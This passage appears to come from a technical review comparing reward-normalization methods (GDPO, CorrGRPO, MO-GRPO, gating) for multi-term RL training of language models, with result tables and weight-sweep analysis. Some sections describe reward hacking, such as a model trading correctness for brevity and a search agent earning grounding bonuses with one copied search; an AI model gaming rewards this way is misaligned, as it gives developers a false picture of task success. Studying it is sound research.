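GDPO scored up to 6.3 points higher than GRPO on AIME, which the paper presents as an improvement, but none of the trained models did better on AIME than its untrained version. Training made the answers much shorter but reduced accuracy somewhat on the hardest problems. GDPO lost less accuracy than joint normalization did, and almost none for the 1.5B model.

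The gains in accuracy are smaller on the two larger models. In the ten comparisons on these models, GDPO scored higher than joint normalization in five, lower in four and the same in one. The abstract's statement that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO" across all settings fits the length results, where GDPO had fewer answers over the limit in all 15 comparisons, but not these accuracy results.

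That pattern fits how per-term normalization penalizes a violation more heavily when it is rarer within a group. As training made overlong responses scarce, each remaining one would have received a larger penalty, even if its answer was correct. A developer who cares mainly about correct answers may not want that.

This doesn't explain why GDPO was also more accurate at 1.5B, but the training curves partly do. Both methods reached nearly full marks for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered further under GDPO than under joint normalization, where it began to decline again after about 400 steps and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply. If the test scores come from the end of the run, part of the accuracy gap depends on stopping at step 500 instead of step 400.

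Liu and colleagues don't mention any repeat runs for this experiment. Sampling each question 16 times reduces the noise in testing one trained model, but a model from a second training run might score differently. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so 6.3 points is about two questions.

The code experiment uses the 7B model, 24,000 programming problems and 400 steps. The task term is the share of test cases a program passes. The length term counts only if the program passes every test case, and an optional third term is 1 if the program compiles and runs without errors. These are the averages over four benchmarks.

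| Reward terms | Method | Test cases passed | Over the length limit | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and length | Joint normalization | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| Tests and length | GDPO | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| Tests, length and errors | Joint normalization | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Tests, length and errors | GDPO | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two reward terms, models trained with GDPO passed more test cases than those trained with joint normalization on all four benchmarks. With three terms, they passed no more on three of the four benchmarks, though they produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors. Adding the third term raised the share of test cases passed by 1.0 point under joint normalization and lowered it by 1.4 points under GDPO. One would expect this if equal weighting dilutes the task term, but the changes are small enough that another run might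 reverse them.

### Changing only the divisor

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted sum from joint normalization and divides it by a number that Hu and colleagues build from correlations:

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / √(Σₖ Σⱼ ρₖⱼ)

where ρₖⱼ is the correlation between terms k and j within the group, and every term has a correlation of 1 with itself. Terms that tie across the group drop out of the sum. The divisor is √K for K uncorrelated terms and K for terms that are perfectly correlated. If a developer accidentally includes the same term twice, the numerator doubles, the divisor becomes 2, and the advantage is the same as with one copy.

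In the running example with raw grades, the divisor is about 0.77, so every advantage is about 1.46 times as large as under joint normalization, and the ranking stays the same.

The change has a larger effect in tied groups. If all four rollouts pass the tests, only the intent term varies and the divisor is 1. CorrGRPO then matches mean-only normalization, so the intent weight doesn't cancel.

The formula can produce very large advantages when two terms are exactly opposed. Suppose two rollouts pass the tests but ignore the user's limits, and two fail the tests but respect the limits. Both terms are scored 0 or 1, with a weight of 1 on the tests and 0.5 on intent. The four correlations then add up to zero, and the divisor is only 0.001, the square root of the 0.000001 added to prevent division by zero. The resulting advantages are about ±250. A recipe with many terms would rarely produce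 such a group, but one with two conflicting yes-or-no terms could often do so. Capping the size of each update, a common safeguard, would limit the damage.

Hu and colleagues prove in an appendix that CorrGRPO and ordinary GRPO push the model in the same direction for any one group. Any difference after training must therefore come from the size of the updates, including each group's weight relative to the others and the size of the advantages relative to any separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

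Joint normalization and CorrGRPO can produce advantages of very different sizes. In the coding recipe, the terms for passing all tests and for speed have weights of 0.6 and 0.2. If only one program in a group of eight passes, it takes half as long as the reference program, and the group ties on everything else, that program's advantage is 2.65 under joint normalization and 0.31 under CorrGRPO.

One experiment tested the method on tool calling with three Qwen models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reward adds separate scores for function names, argument names, argument values and format. Compared with GRPO, the method raised the share of completely correct calls from 63.4% to 67.6% for the first model, 57.8% to 59.2% for the second, and 62.0% to 63.4% for the third. The test set had 80 examples, so these gains amount to about three, one and one more correct answers. On API-Bank, a separate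 benchmark, the gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points. Neither this comparison nor one on agent security included GDPO.

### GDPO as another group's baseline

The coding experiment by Hu and colleagues is a useful outside test of GDPO. They favour a third method, so they have less reason than GDPO's inventors to make it look good, but also less reason to tune it. They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 2,641 LeetCode problems and measured how often a model's first program passed every test. The table gives averages over a held-out LeetCode set and three other benchmarks.

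| Model size | Untrained | Joint normalization | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO matched joint normalization at the three smaller sizes and beat it by 1.6 points at 7B, where joint normalization left the model slightly worse than before training. Several of the recipe's seven reward terms overlap heavily, because a program can't run unless it compiles and can't compile without valid syntax. Per-term normalization doesn't remove that overlap.

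CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size. The largest gap was on the LeetCode problems at 7B, where it solved 55 of 228, against 37 for GDPO and 36 for joint normalization. That gap is about twice the margin of error expected from a test of this size. At 0.5B, CorrGRPO solved 9 problems, GDPO 8 and joint normalization 7. The paper also reports that CorrGRPO has the best trade-offs between correctness and speed, but the speed measure covers only programs that passed every test, which for the smallest model means at most nine programs.

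Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between nearly equivalent methods. Hu and colleagues replaced the divisor in the final batch step of GDPO at 7B with one based on correlations. This multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same number, so it should change little. But the average score fell from 48.9% to 48.2%, and the score on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, fell by 2.4 points. GDPO's 1.6-point lead over joint normalization isn't much larger than the 0.7-point drop in the average.

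Other parts of the algorithm mattered at least as much. Two GRPO variants, CISPO and DAPO, kept the usual jointly normalized advantage and still did better than GDPO at 7B, reaching 50.3% and 50.7%. CISPO changes how the objective clips probability ratios. DAPO allows larger increases in probability and skips groups that tie on accuracy. Adding CorrGRPO's divisor raised CISPO's average by 1.3 points and DAPO's by 0.2.

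The coding table omits mean-only normalization, which is the most important comparison for CorrGRPO because both methods stop the division from enlarging small differences in tied groups. Hu and colleagues note that their models usually kept more variety in their outputs during training, and suggest that this helped the models explore. Smaller updates could also preserve variety, whether or not their size depended on correlations. A mean-only run, or a GRPO run with smaller updates, would help show whether the correlations themselves contribute anything.

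Results from image generation also give GDPO some support. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that GDPO balanced following the prompt and producing attractive images better than a simple weighted sum did.

### Terms that pull in opposite directions

Success is harder to define when improving one term tends to worsen another. Ichihara and colleagues created such a conflict using AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. One reward came from a model of human preferences that tends to favour long answers. The other was highest when the answer's length was within 10% of a reference text's, and fell as the length moved further outside that range.

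| Model | Method | Preference score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Untrained | 5.55 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | Joint normalization | 5.81 | 0.36 |
| Qwen | Mean-only normalization | 6.24 | 0.34 |
| Qwen | MO-GRPO | 5.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama | Untrained | 5.26 | 0.42 |
| Llama | Joint normalization | 5.56 | 0.37 |
| Llama | Mean-only normalization | 5.90 | 0.34 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 5.28 | 0.42 |

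Joint and mean-only normalization raised the preference score and lowered the length score, while MO-GRPO barely changed either. The researchers call this the best behaviour when two important aims conflict, but skipping the training would have produced nearly the same scores. The result fits the algebra, in which equally weighted terms produce the weakest updates when they are most opposed. It also confirms that MO-GRPO stops the preference score from dominating. The test doesn't include a separate judge, which would be needed to tell whether the answers improved.

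The most negative evidence about per-term normalization comes from a search agent with five reward terms. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) labels the agent's four failed runs G1 to G4. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The terms were the answer's word overlap with a reference answer (F1), its grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and an action penalty. Verma calls the method GDPO, for Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, but says it is not NVIDIA's GDPO.

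| Run | Design | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Five terms, each normalized separately | Failed; no score measured |
| G2 | Terms based on search strategy | Crashed or unstable; no score measured |
| G3 | Strategy terms with a gate | Ran out of memory at about step 213 |
| G4 | "Budgeted marginal utility" | No learning by about step 250 |

None of them beat Verma's earlier agent, v5, which used a single reward with a gate that made the other terms depend on correctness. Verma attributes this to the terms being correlated, when the method needs them to be independent. An agent that searches well also tends to ground its answers well and cost more, so normalizing each term separately produces updates that partly cancel one another.

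The conflict arises because the searches that improve an answer also incur a penalty. Correlation alone wouldn't cause it, since F1 and grounding rise together and their standardized scores reinforce each other. Three of the five terms discourage effort, so with equal weights the penalties could outweigh correctness. Suppose F1 and grounding have a correlation of 0.6, the three penalty scores have correlations of 0.6 with one another, and F1 and grounding each have a correlation of −0.4 with every penalty. By Theorem 2 from Ichihara and colleagues, each penalty then has a correlation of 0.63 with the advantage, and F1 only 0.18. This version of Verma's explanation is plausible, but a larger weight on F1 might solve the problem without a gate.

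Verma calls the four failures "a clean negative", which is more than the record supports. One person ran and interpreted all the experiments. G1 and G2 have no measured score, and G3's memory failure is unrelated to whether reward terms are independent. The four runs also changed the terms themselves, so they don't all test the same idea.

The baseline also had the advantage of Clip-Cov, a safeguard that limits updates on the tokens most responsible for making the model's outputs less varied. The results table lists Clip-Cov only for v5. Verma had tried four earlier versions with weaker safeguards or none, and all collapsed or became unstable. A run without Clip-Cov might therefore have failed regardless of how it normalized the reward.

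The baseline's score is also uncertain. Its best result on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 66.7% on about 36 questions. When Verma tested v5 on 500 questions, one evaluation gave 44.0% and another 55.6%. Verma reports this correction and uses it to warn against small test sets.

In the logs of the G runs, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and stepping in when that number passes roughly 1.5 times its usual level, a rule of thumb based only on these runs. A developer trying per-term normalization on an agent could watch for the same change, because the agent may already have stopped searching sensibly by the time the composite reward drops.

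## Experiments that vary the weights

In a weight sweep, a developer trains the same model several times, changing only the weight on one reward term. For the coding agent from the running example, the developer might try intent weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, then compare how often the resulting agents pass the tests and how often they change the public interface. Most comparisons of normalization methods use a single set of weights, so they provide little evidence of how much a developer can control a model's behavior by changing a weight.

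When a sweep works as expected, the behaviour that a term scores changes steadily in one direction as the term's weight increases. For example, each increase in the intent weight should lead to fewer interface changes. Other measures may reverse direction as the weight rises. A mild length penalty can raise accuracy by removing pointless text, but a strong one can lower it by cutting useful reasoning.

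Sweeping the weights takes a lot of compute. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on reasoning about videos, notes that multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the normalized advantage unchanged, so a reward with three terms has two ratios to tune. Trying four values of each ratio takes 16 runs, without repeats. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters, and their slowest runs took at least 576 GPU-hours, or three days on eight GPUs. Sixteen runs of that length would take more than 9,000 GPU-hours. Published sweeps therefore tend to test only a few settings, often with one run each.

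### Orderly results

In *When Rewards Disagree*, responses get shorter as the length weight rises. With weights of 1 on format and 2 on the task, adding a length weight of 1 cut the average response from 1,180 to 931 tokens and raised the first of three accuracy scores from 62.4 to 63.2. Equal weights on all three terms cut the average to 846 tokens, but that score fell to 59.8. Equal weights double both the length and format weights relative to the task weight, so length may not explain the whole drop.

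Nohara and colleagues trained three models on maths, and one also on code, with several kinds of length penalty at several strengths. In many of these settings, accuracy peaked at a medium length. Without a penalty, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 19.5% on AIME 2024 with answers of over 12,000 tokens. With the best penalty, it scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The gain is one or two of the 30 questions, but similar peaks appeared on other tests. Where accuracy fell at long lengths, the model's most common answer to a question was still improving, but individual attempts differed from it more often.

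*ProSR* (2026), on spatial reasoning about images, tested two weights separately at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. The average benchmark scores were 68.5, 69.3 and 69.0 for one weight and 68.8, 69.3 and 69.1 for the other. The paper concludes that its method doesn't depend on a narrow choice of weights. That is a fair conclusion, but the scores varied by less than a point over a fourfold range of weights, so the terms may also have little effect in this range.

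### GDPO's length weight

Liu and colleagues varied the length weight when training DeepSeek-R1-7B to test whether a lower weight would make the model prioritize correctness. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and the length limit at 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | Joint: AIME answers over the limit | Joint: average over the limit, five tests | Joint: AIME accuracy | GDPO: AIME answers over the limit | GDPO: average over the limit, five tests | GDPO: AIME accuracy |
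|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.9% | 52.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 54.7% |

Every weight cut the share of overlong AIME answers from 85.6% to below 5%. Lowering the weight from 0.75 to 0.5 slightly reduced these violations under both methods, although a weaker penalty should increase them. The differences are very small. With 16 answers to each of 30 questions, a change from 2.1% to 2.5% is about two answers. Violations rose clearly only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

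AIME accuracy rises more steadily under joint normalization, by about one point with each cut in the weight. But the total gain of 3.1 points equals about one question's worth, and the average over all five tests shows no steady trend (68.3%, 67.8%, 68.7% and 68.8%).

Liu and colleagues attribute the flat response to a difference in difficulty. Keeping an answer short is easier than getting it right, so the model learns the length term first unless the correctness term is weighted much more heavily.

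Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple version of this problem, in which a model chooses between two ways of answering. One always earns the easy reward, such as brevity. The other tries for the hard reward, such as correctness, and succeeds with probability ρ. Some responses may earn both rewards, but they add the same amount to each side. With weights w_hard and w_easy, trying for the hard reward has the higher expected return only if

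ρ · w_hard > w_easy

Li and colleagues prove that, with equal weights and ρ below 1, the average GRPO update leads to the easy behaviour, even if the model starts out more likely to produce the hard one. In one of their runs, a small Qwen model earned equal rewards for being correct and for using fewer than 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the trained model answered only "1", which is wrong.

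Similar reasoning fits the sweep by Liu and colleagues. Going over the limit lowers the reward by the length weight w, so it increases the expected reward only if the extra reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer by more than w. At a weight of 1, this is impossible. At 0.5 the chance must rise by more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 by more than 25. Few problems probably gain 50 points from longer reasoning, which would explain why the model followed the limit less strictly only at the lowest weight.

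Joint normalization may have contributed to this pattern by cancelling the length weight in groups where all the answers are correct but differ in length. The training configuration filters groups by total reward, so it would keep these groups. GDPO preserves the weight in them as long as enough other groups differ on correctness, yet its results also barely changed when the weight dropped from 0.75 to 0.5. Unequal difficulty therefore seems to explain more of the pattern.

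The large penalty GDPO gives rare violations may also matter. In a group of 16, a single overlong answer has a standardized length score of −√15, or about −3.87. If half the group is correct, including the overlong answer, that answer's advantage before the batch step is 1 − 3.87w. This is −0.94 at a weight of 0.5 and about zero at 0.25, so only the lowest weight stops discouraging the answer. Under joint normalization, the same answer's advantage reaches zero at a weight of about 0.53, yet violations did not rise at 0.5, so this arithmetic can explain only part of the result.

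On the writing tasks in *CONCUR* (2026), GDPO scored below the paper's own method whether the secondary weight was 1, 0.5 or 0. The paper's method adjusts the secondary scores differently in each group. Liu and colleagues found that changing the weight had a steadier effect when they gave the length reward only for correct answers.

### The Dark Room runs

The cancelled weight has much clearer effects in Wang's experiments. Wang planned 74 training runs, and nearly all of them finished. Wang also published hashes of the predictions in advance so that readers could check the predictions against the outcomes.

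Most of the agents play ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks with up to 50 steps. At each step, the agent predicts where it will be next, whether it will see any objects, and what state the containers will be in. A program compares the prediction with the next observation and computes a score Φ from 0 to 1. The reward for step t is λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where λ is the coefficient, so the agent earns reward for predicting better than it did one step earlier. These rewards add up to at most λ over a run, compared with 10 points for completing the task.

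The table gives success rates for Qwen3-4B, averaged over the last six checks during training. Each check used 32 games.

| Prediction reward | Normalization or other change | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Joint | 49.5% |
| λ = 0.01 | Joint | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.03 | Joint | 0.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | Joint | 1.0% |
| λ = 0.1 | Mean-only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean-only | 52.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | Joint, dropping groups where every run failed | 39.6% |
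| λ = 0.1 | Per-term, in two runs | 31.2% and 42.2% |
| λ reduced slowly to zero | Joint | 0.0% |
| λ reduced quickly to zero | Joint | 40.1% |

Raising the prediction reward's coefficient from 0 to 0.01 cut success from about half to almost nothing, and raising it another tenfold made no further difference. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. With that change, success was about the same with or without the prediction reward.

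The collapse reinforces itself. In groups where every run fails, only the small terms affect the advantage, so the agents drift toward predictable behaviour, fail more often and produce more such groups. In a replay, a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent.

The tenfold sweep is weaker evidence for cancellation than it appears. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for λ of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, which fits a cancelled coefficient. But at λ = 0.01, the per-step prediction reward is at most a tenth of the 0.1 penalty for an invalid action. If the penalty supplied most of the spread, the advantages would be about the same size whatever the value of λ. Wang replies that the baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed, and that the collapsed agents predicted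 almost perfectly. This is a good argument, but the logs contain only batch averages of each term, so they can't show how much of the spread each term supplied.

Per-term normalization avoided the collapse but did worse than mean-only normalization. Wang's version standardized the prediction reward separately and limited its contribution to the size of λ. In a fuller test of 140 games, the two runs completed 27.9% and 32.1% of tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for baselines with the same random seeds. Per-term normalization magnifies even tiny differences in the prediction reward, so training kept pushing the agents to predict well.

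Larger models collapsed too, with success falling to zero at step 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 85 for the 4-billion one and step 65 for the 8-billion one. Wang had predicted that the largest model would take longest to collapse. Training also collapsed with groups of 8 and 16, and on a shopping task called WebShop. Three methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation avoided collapse with the same prediction reward: PPO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other runs, and one that standardizes over the whole batch.

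Most of these results come from single runs on one model family, with a quarter of the usual training budget. The drop from 50% to zero is far too large to be noise, and it recurred in many runs. The partial rescues scored between 31% and 42%, close enough that another seed could change their order.

### Spread that changes during training

Wang's two schedules for reducing the coefficient λ show that timing can matter more than size. The fast schedule finished while the agents were still improving, and they did not collapse. Under the slow one, behaviour began to worsen at about step 57, when λ had fallen only to 0.068, and it did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when there was almost no prediction reward. Wang also took a run that had already collapsed and switched it to mean-only normalization for 50 steps, but it still completed no tasks.

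A fixed weight can likewise have a large effect early in training and little later, because a reward term drops out of the advantage once it is constant, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) notes. In the maths runs by Liu and colleagues, the length term came close to constant after about 100 of the 500 steps. In practice it never becomes exactly constant, and a single overlong answer brings it back into the advantage for that group. Under joint normalization, adjusting the weight can also have less effect as training goes on. Gwak and Ritter note that a weight generally keeps its effect only in groups whose answers score differently on the main term, and such groups can become rarer as the model improves.

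*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* lowers the length coefficient as the average length reward approaches its maximum, so the developer chooses a rule for changing the weight instead of a fixed number. The rule depends on accurate scores. When the researchers set a share of the length rewards to zero to imitate a faulty scorer, the length term appeared to have more room for improvement, and its variance could rise even though no response had changed length.

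Short sweeps over weights are risky when the spread of a reward changes during training. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a lower weight on the secondary reward delayed the collapse in correctness without preventing it. A developer who compared weights after the first few hundred steps might choose one that fails later.

### Differences between identical runs

In some sweeps, the results vary too erratically for any simple account of how the weights affect them. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop reasoning once it had enough information. They varied the weights on accuracy and on a length reward that favours short correct answers. The following results are averaged over five maths benchmarks and sorted by the ratio of the two weights.

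| Length weight / accuracy weight | Ratio | Average tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0.9 | 0 | 3,974 | 62.4% |
| 1.0 / 1.5 | 0.67 | 4,547 | 62.4% |
| 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.90 | 3,243 | 61.8% |
| 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.11 | 2,710 | 63.3% |
| 1.5 / 1.0 | 1.50 | 4,482 | 60.3% |

Responses were longer at a ratio of 0.67 than with no length reward. They were shortest at 1.11, then longer again at 1.50. Han and colleagues suggest that the accuracy reward still dominates at high length weights because it is either 0 or 1, while the length reward has a narrower range. But that mismatch exists at every setting and shrinks as the length weight rises, so it can't explain why a higher weight produced longer answers. Chance is a simpler explanation, but the table can't confirm it because it gives only one result per setting.

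Identical settings can produce different outcomes. Nohara and colleagues' run at one penalty strength failed because the probabilities computed by the text-generation software and the training software briefly diverged. They restarted the run with the same configuration, it finished normally, and they reported the second result. Across Liu and colleagues' five tool-calling runs, the number of steps GDPO took to learn the format varied. Outcomes varied more when Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict observations through an extra loss instead of a reward. Two seeds ended at zero, and the third completed 85% of tasks.

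A developer can estimate how many repeats a sweep needs. If s is the standard deviation between repeated runs and d is the true difference between two weights, then an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level takes about

n ≈ 16 s² / d²

runs per weight. Wang's three baseline runs scored 42.9%, 40.7% and 48.6% in the fuller test, so s is about 4 points, including the noise from testing on only 140 games. Detecting a 5-point difference would then take about 11 runs of each weight. By that standard, single runs can show a collapse, but they can't find the best of several sensible weights.

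Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested several weights for an extra reward, with enough repeats to detect differences between them. The reward scores each part of a maths solution by sampling continuations from it and checking how many reach the right answer. They added this score to the advantage after normalization, so normalization could not cancel its weight. Runs with different weights but the same seed saw the same prompts, which removed some of the noise. Over 14 seeds, weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gave the same accuracy as ordinary GRPO to within 3 points. Over eight seeds, a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points.

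The weight of 5 failed even though the extra reward's update still closely matched an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. The model moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as it did with low weights, by a standard measure of difference between models. A weight can therefore be too high even if it doesn't cancel and the term rewards the right thing. Singh and colleagues also report that none of the extra rewards in a 43-run sweep on a larger model beat the average gain from ordinary GRPO. Only pilot runs on Phi-4 looked positive, and each used a single seed.

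### Weights tuned on another model or dataset

Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another. Their two-way choice suggests a reason. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the secondary weight must stay below 0.6 times the weight on correctness, but at 5% it must stay below 0.05 times that weight. A weaker model or a harder dataset therefore needs a lower secondary weight, and a single weight for a whole dataset may be safe on the easy problems and harmful on the hard ones.

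The spread of a term also differs between models. Nohara and colleagues measured how much response length varied among answers to the same prompt during the first ten training steps. The standard deviation divided by the average length was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for a DeepSeek model of about the same size. At the same average length, a penalty proportional to length would therefore vary about 2.4 times as much among the Qwen model's answers to a prompt. Under joint normalization, copying the weight from one model to the other would change the priority between length and correctness. Per-term normalization corrects for this spread, but it doesn't make the harder task easier.

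The best weight can depend on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base did best with a length penalty and medium-length answers. On the harder AIME 2025, its accuracy rose with length across the whole range that Nohara and colleagues tried. They conclude that the best penalty strength varies between methods and models. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) also found that a length penalty had much less effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model than on a 7-billion-parameter one. It warns that accuracy can collapse once answers become shorter than the model needs, so a sweep on one model may not show how close another is to that point.

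### What a sweep should record

To diagnose a flat or erratic sweep, a developer should log each reward term's standard deviation within groups, share of tied groups, and correlation with the advantage, as well as its average and the final accuracy. If a weight has no effect and most groups tie on the other terms, cancellation is the likely cause. If the groups are mixed but the model reaches full marks on one term almost at once, unequal difficulty is more likely. Logging these figures throughout the run shows when the spread changes, and repeating at least the best and worst settings gives some idea of the noise.

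A sweep should also include a weight of zero. Wang's three coefficients all produced about the same success rate, which would have looked like a stable result without the zero-weight baseline. Success should be measured separately, because a collapsed agent can do very well on the small terms. In Wang's replay, only 0.5% of the collapsed agent's actions were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent.

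## Gates, constraints and other ways to set priority

A weight sets an exchange rate between reward terms, so enough of one term can always make up for too little of another. That rate is hard to choose, and normalization can change it afterward. Some methods replace the fixed weight with a condition, a target or a rule that adjusts the weight during training. Others keep the terms separate for longer, so that they don't all apply to the same tokens or train the same policy.

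### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Gating gives the reward for one term only when another has reached a threshold. In the version Liu and colleagues tested, the length reward is 1 if the answer is both correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise. A short wrong answer gets nothing, so the model can't get the easier length reward without also answering correctly.

The gate also changes when a longer answer is worthwhile. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it stays within the limit and q if it goes over. Correctness has a weight of 1 and length a weight of w. Going over the limit has an expected reward of q either way. Staying within it has an expected reward of p + w without the gate and p(1 + w) with it. Going over therefore pays if

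q − p > w without the gate, and q > (1 + w) p with it.

At a weight of 1, raising the chance of success from 20% to 50% justifies a long answer with the gate but not without the gate. If the model already solves the problem 90% of the time, no further improvement justifies a long answer. The gate should therefore relax the limit mainly on hard problems.

The results fit this. When Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with GDPO and a length weight of 1, adding the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong AIME answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier test set, overlong answers rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%. No ungated run on this model matched the 55.4% it scored on AIME before this training. The gated run exceeded that score by 2.3 points, which is less than the value of one of the 30 questions.

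To see how the gate changes the advantages, suppose that in a group of eight answers, three are correct and short, one is correct but too long, and four are wrong and short. Both terms have a weight of 1, and the per-term figures are taken before GDPO's batch step.

| Answer | Joint, no gate | Joint, gated | Per-term, no gate | Per-term, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 2.29 |
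| Correct but too long | −0.77 | 0.13 | −1.65 | 0.23 |
| Wrong and short | −0.77 | −0.94 | −0.62 | −1.77 |

Without the gate, joint normalization treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones alike, and per-term normalization discourages the long correct answer more. With the gate, both methods slightly encourage the long correct answer and discourage the wrong ones.

The gate fixes the problem with tied groups only when every answer in the group is wrong. The gated length reward is then zero for all of them, so the model no longer learns to give shorter wrong answers. If every answer is correct, the gate has no effect, and joint normalization still cancels the length weight.

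Liu and colleagues also repeated their weight sweep with the gate in place.

| Length weight | Joint: AIME answers over the limit | Joint: AIME accuracy | GDPO: AIME answers over the limit | GDPO: AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29.2% | 53.3% | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.75 | 38.3% | 55.5% | 31.9% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 56.5% | 32.1% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 56.8% | 32.8% | 57.7% |

With the gate, every cut in the weight produces more overlong answers, as it should, whereas without it a cut sometimes produced fewer. Liu and colleagues call the increase steady, which is fair for joint normalization, but under GDPO nearly all of the increase comes from the first cut. The extra length also didn't help GDPO on AIME, where accuracy was the same at weights of 1.0 and 0.25.

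With the gate, GDPO reached higher accuracy than joint normalization when their answers went over the limit about as often. Across all five test sets, GDPO at a weight of 0.5 went over the limit in 12.3% of answers, with an average accuracy of 70.8%. Joint normalization at a weight of 1.0 went over in 10.7%, with an average accuracy of 68.3%. Comparing runs with similar violation rates is fairer than comparing runs with the same weight, because the same weight has different effects under the two methods.

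A developer who uses a gate still has to choose the threshold, the weight of the gated term, and which term comes first. The weight matters less for keeping answers correct, but it still determines how much longer an answer may get for a given gain in accuracy.

### A smooth gate for a search agent

Verma adopted a gate after a reward without one went wrong. The search agent's reward was at first a weighted sum of five terms (F1, a grounding bonus and three penalties), each of which counted whether or not the answer was right.

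At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50 and about 88% of its answers were grounded, but exact answers had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302 with very long, truncated outputs. Verma suspected the length limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

In the log, the agent was making only about one search per question at step 1,000. This suggests it had learned something simpler than searching a lot to look diligent, which is Verma's explanation. One search with an answer copied from the results earns the grounding bonus and avoids nearly all the penalties, so it scores well on four of the five terms even when the answer is wrong.

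The replacement multiplies the other four terms by a gate that opens gradually:

R = F + F · σ(F) · (grounding − penalties)

where F is the F1 score and σ is the sigmoid function. The gate F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Verma prefers a smooth gate to an all-or-nothing one partly because it gives partial credit. If two answers are both half right, the better-grounded one scores higher, while a gate that opened only for perfect answers would give neither a grounding bonus. Verma also argues that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, but that isn't a good reason to prefer it, since the training update uses the value of the reward and never differentiates it.

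The penalties in the formula also need to be small. If they exceed the grounding bonus by more than about 1.37, a perfect answer gets a negative reward, which is lower than the zero given to a completely wrong answer. A developer can prevent this by capping the sum of the penalties.

The evidence for the gate is mixed. Verma's best agent used it, but that agent also used Clip-Cov, the safeguard against a loss of variety in the model's outputs. In a later comparison, a run with the plain sum and no gate did worse but didn't collapse, so the earlier collapse wasn't an inevitable result of adding the terms. Verma concludes from these runs that gating improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. A run on F1 alone collapsed at about step 600, after the agent began making large numbers of pointless searches. The comparison table describes these outcomes in words and gives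 no scores.

### What a gate does to failed attempts

A reward term gated on success contributes nothing when the model fails. That is harmless for a length term, because being concise doesn't make a wrong answer useful. It matters much more if the gated term measures something the user asked for.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent counts the intent term only if the tests pass. Rollouts C and D fail, so both score zero, even though C followed the request more closely. Rollout A ignores part of the request but passes the tests, so it scores above both of them whatever scale the judge uses. On a hard prompt where every attempt fails, the model learns nothing about respecting the user's limits. A failed attempt can still harm the user if it rewrites the public interface, while one that stays within the limits leaves the user no worse off.

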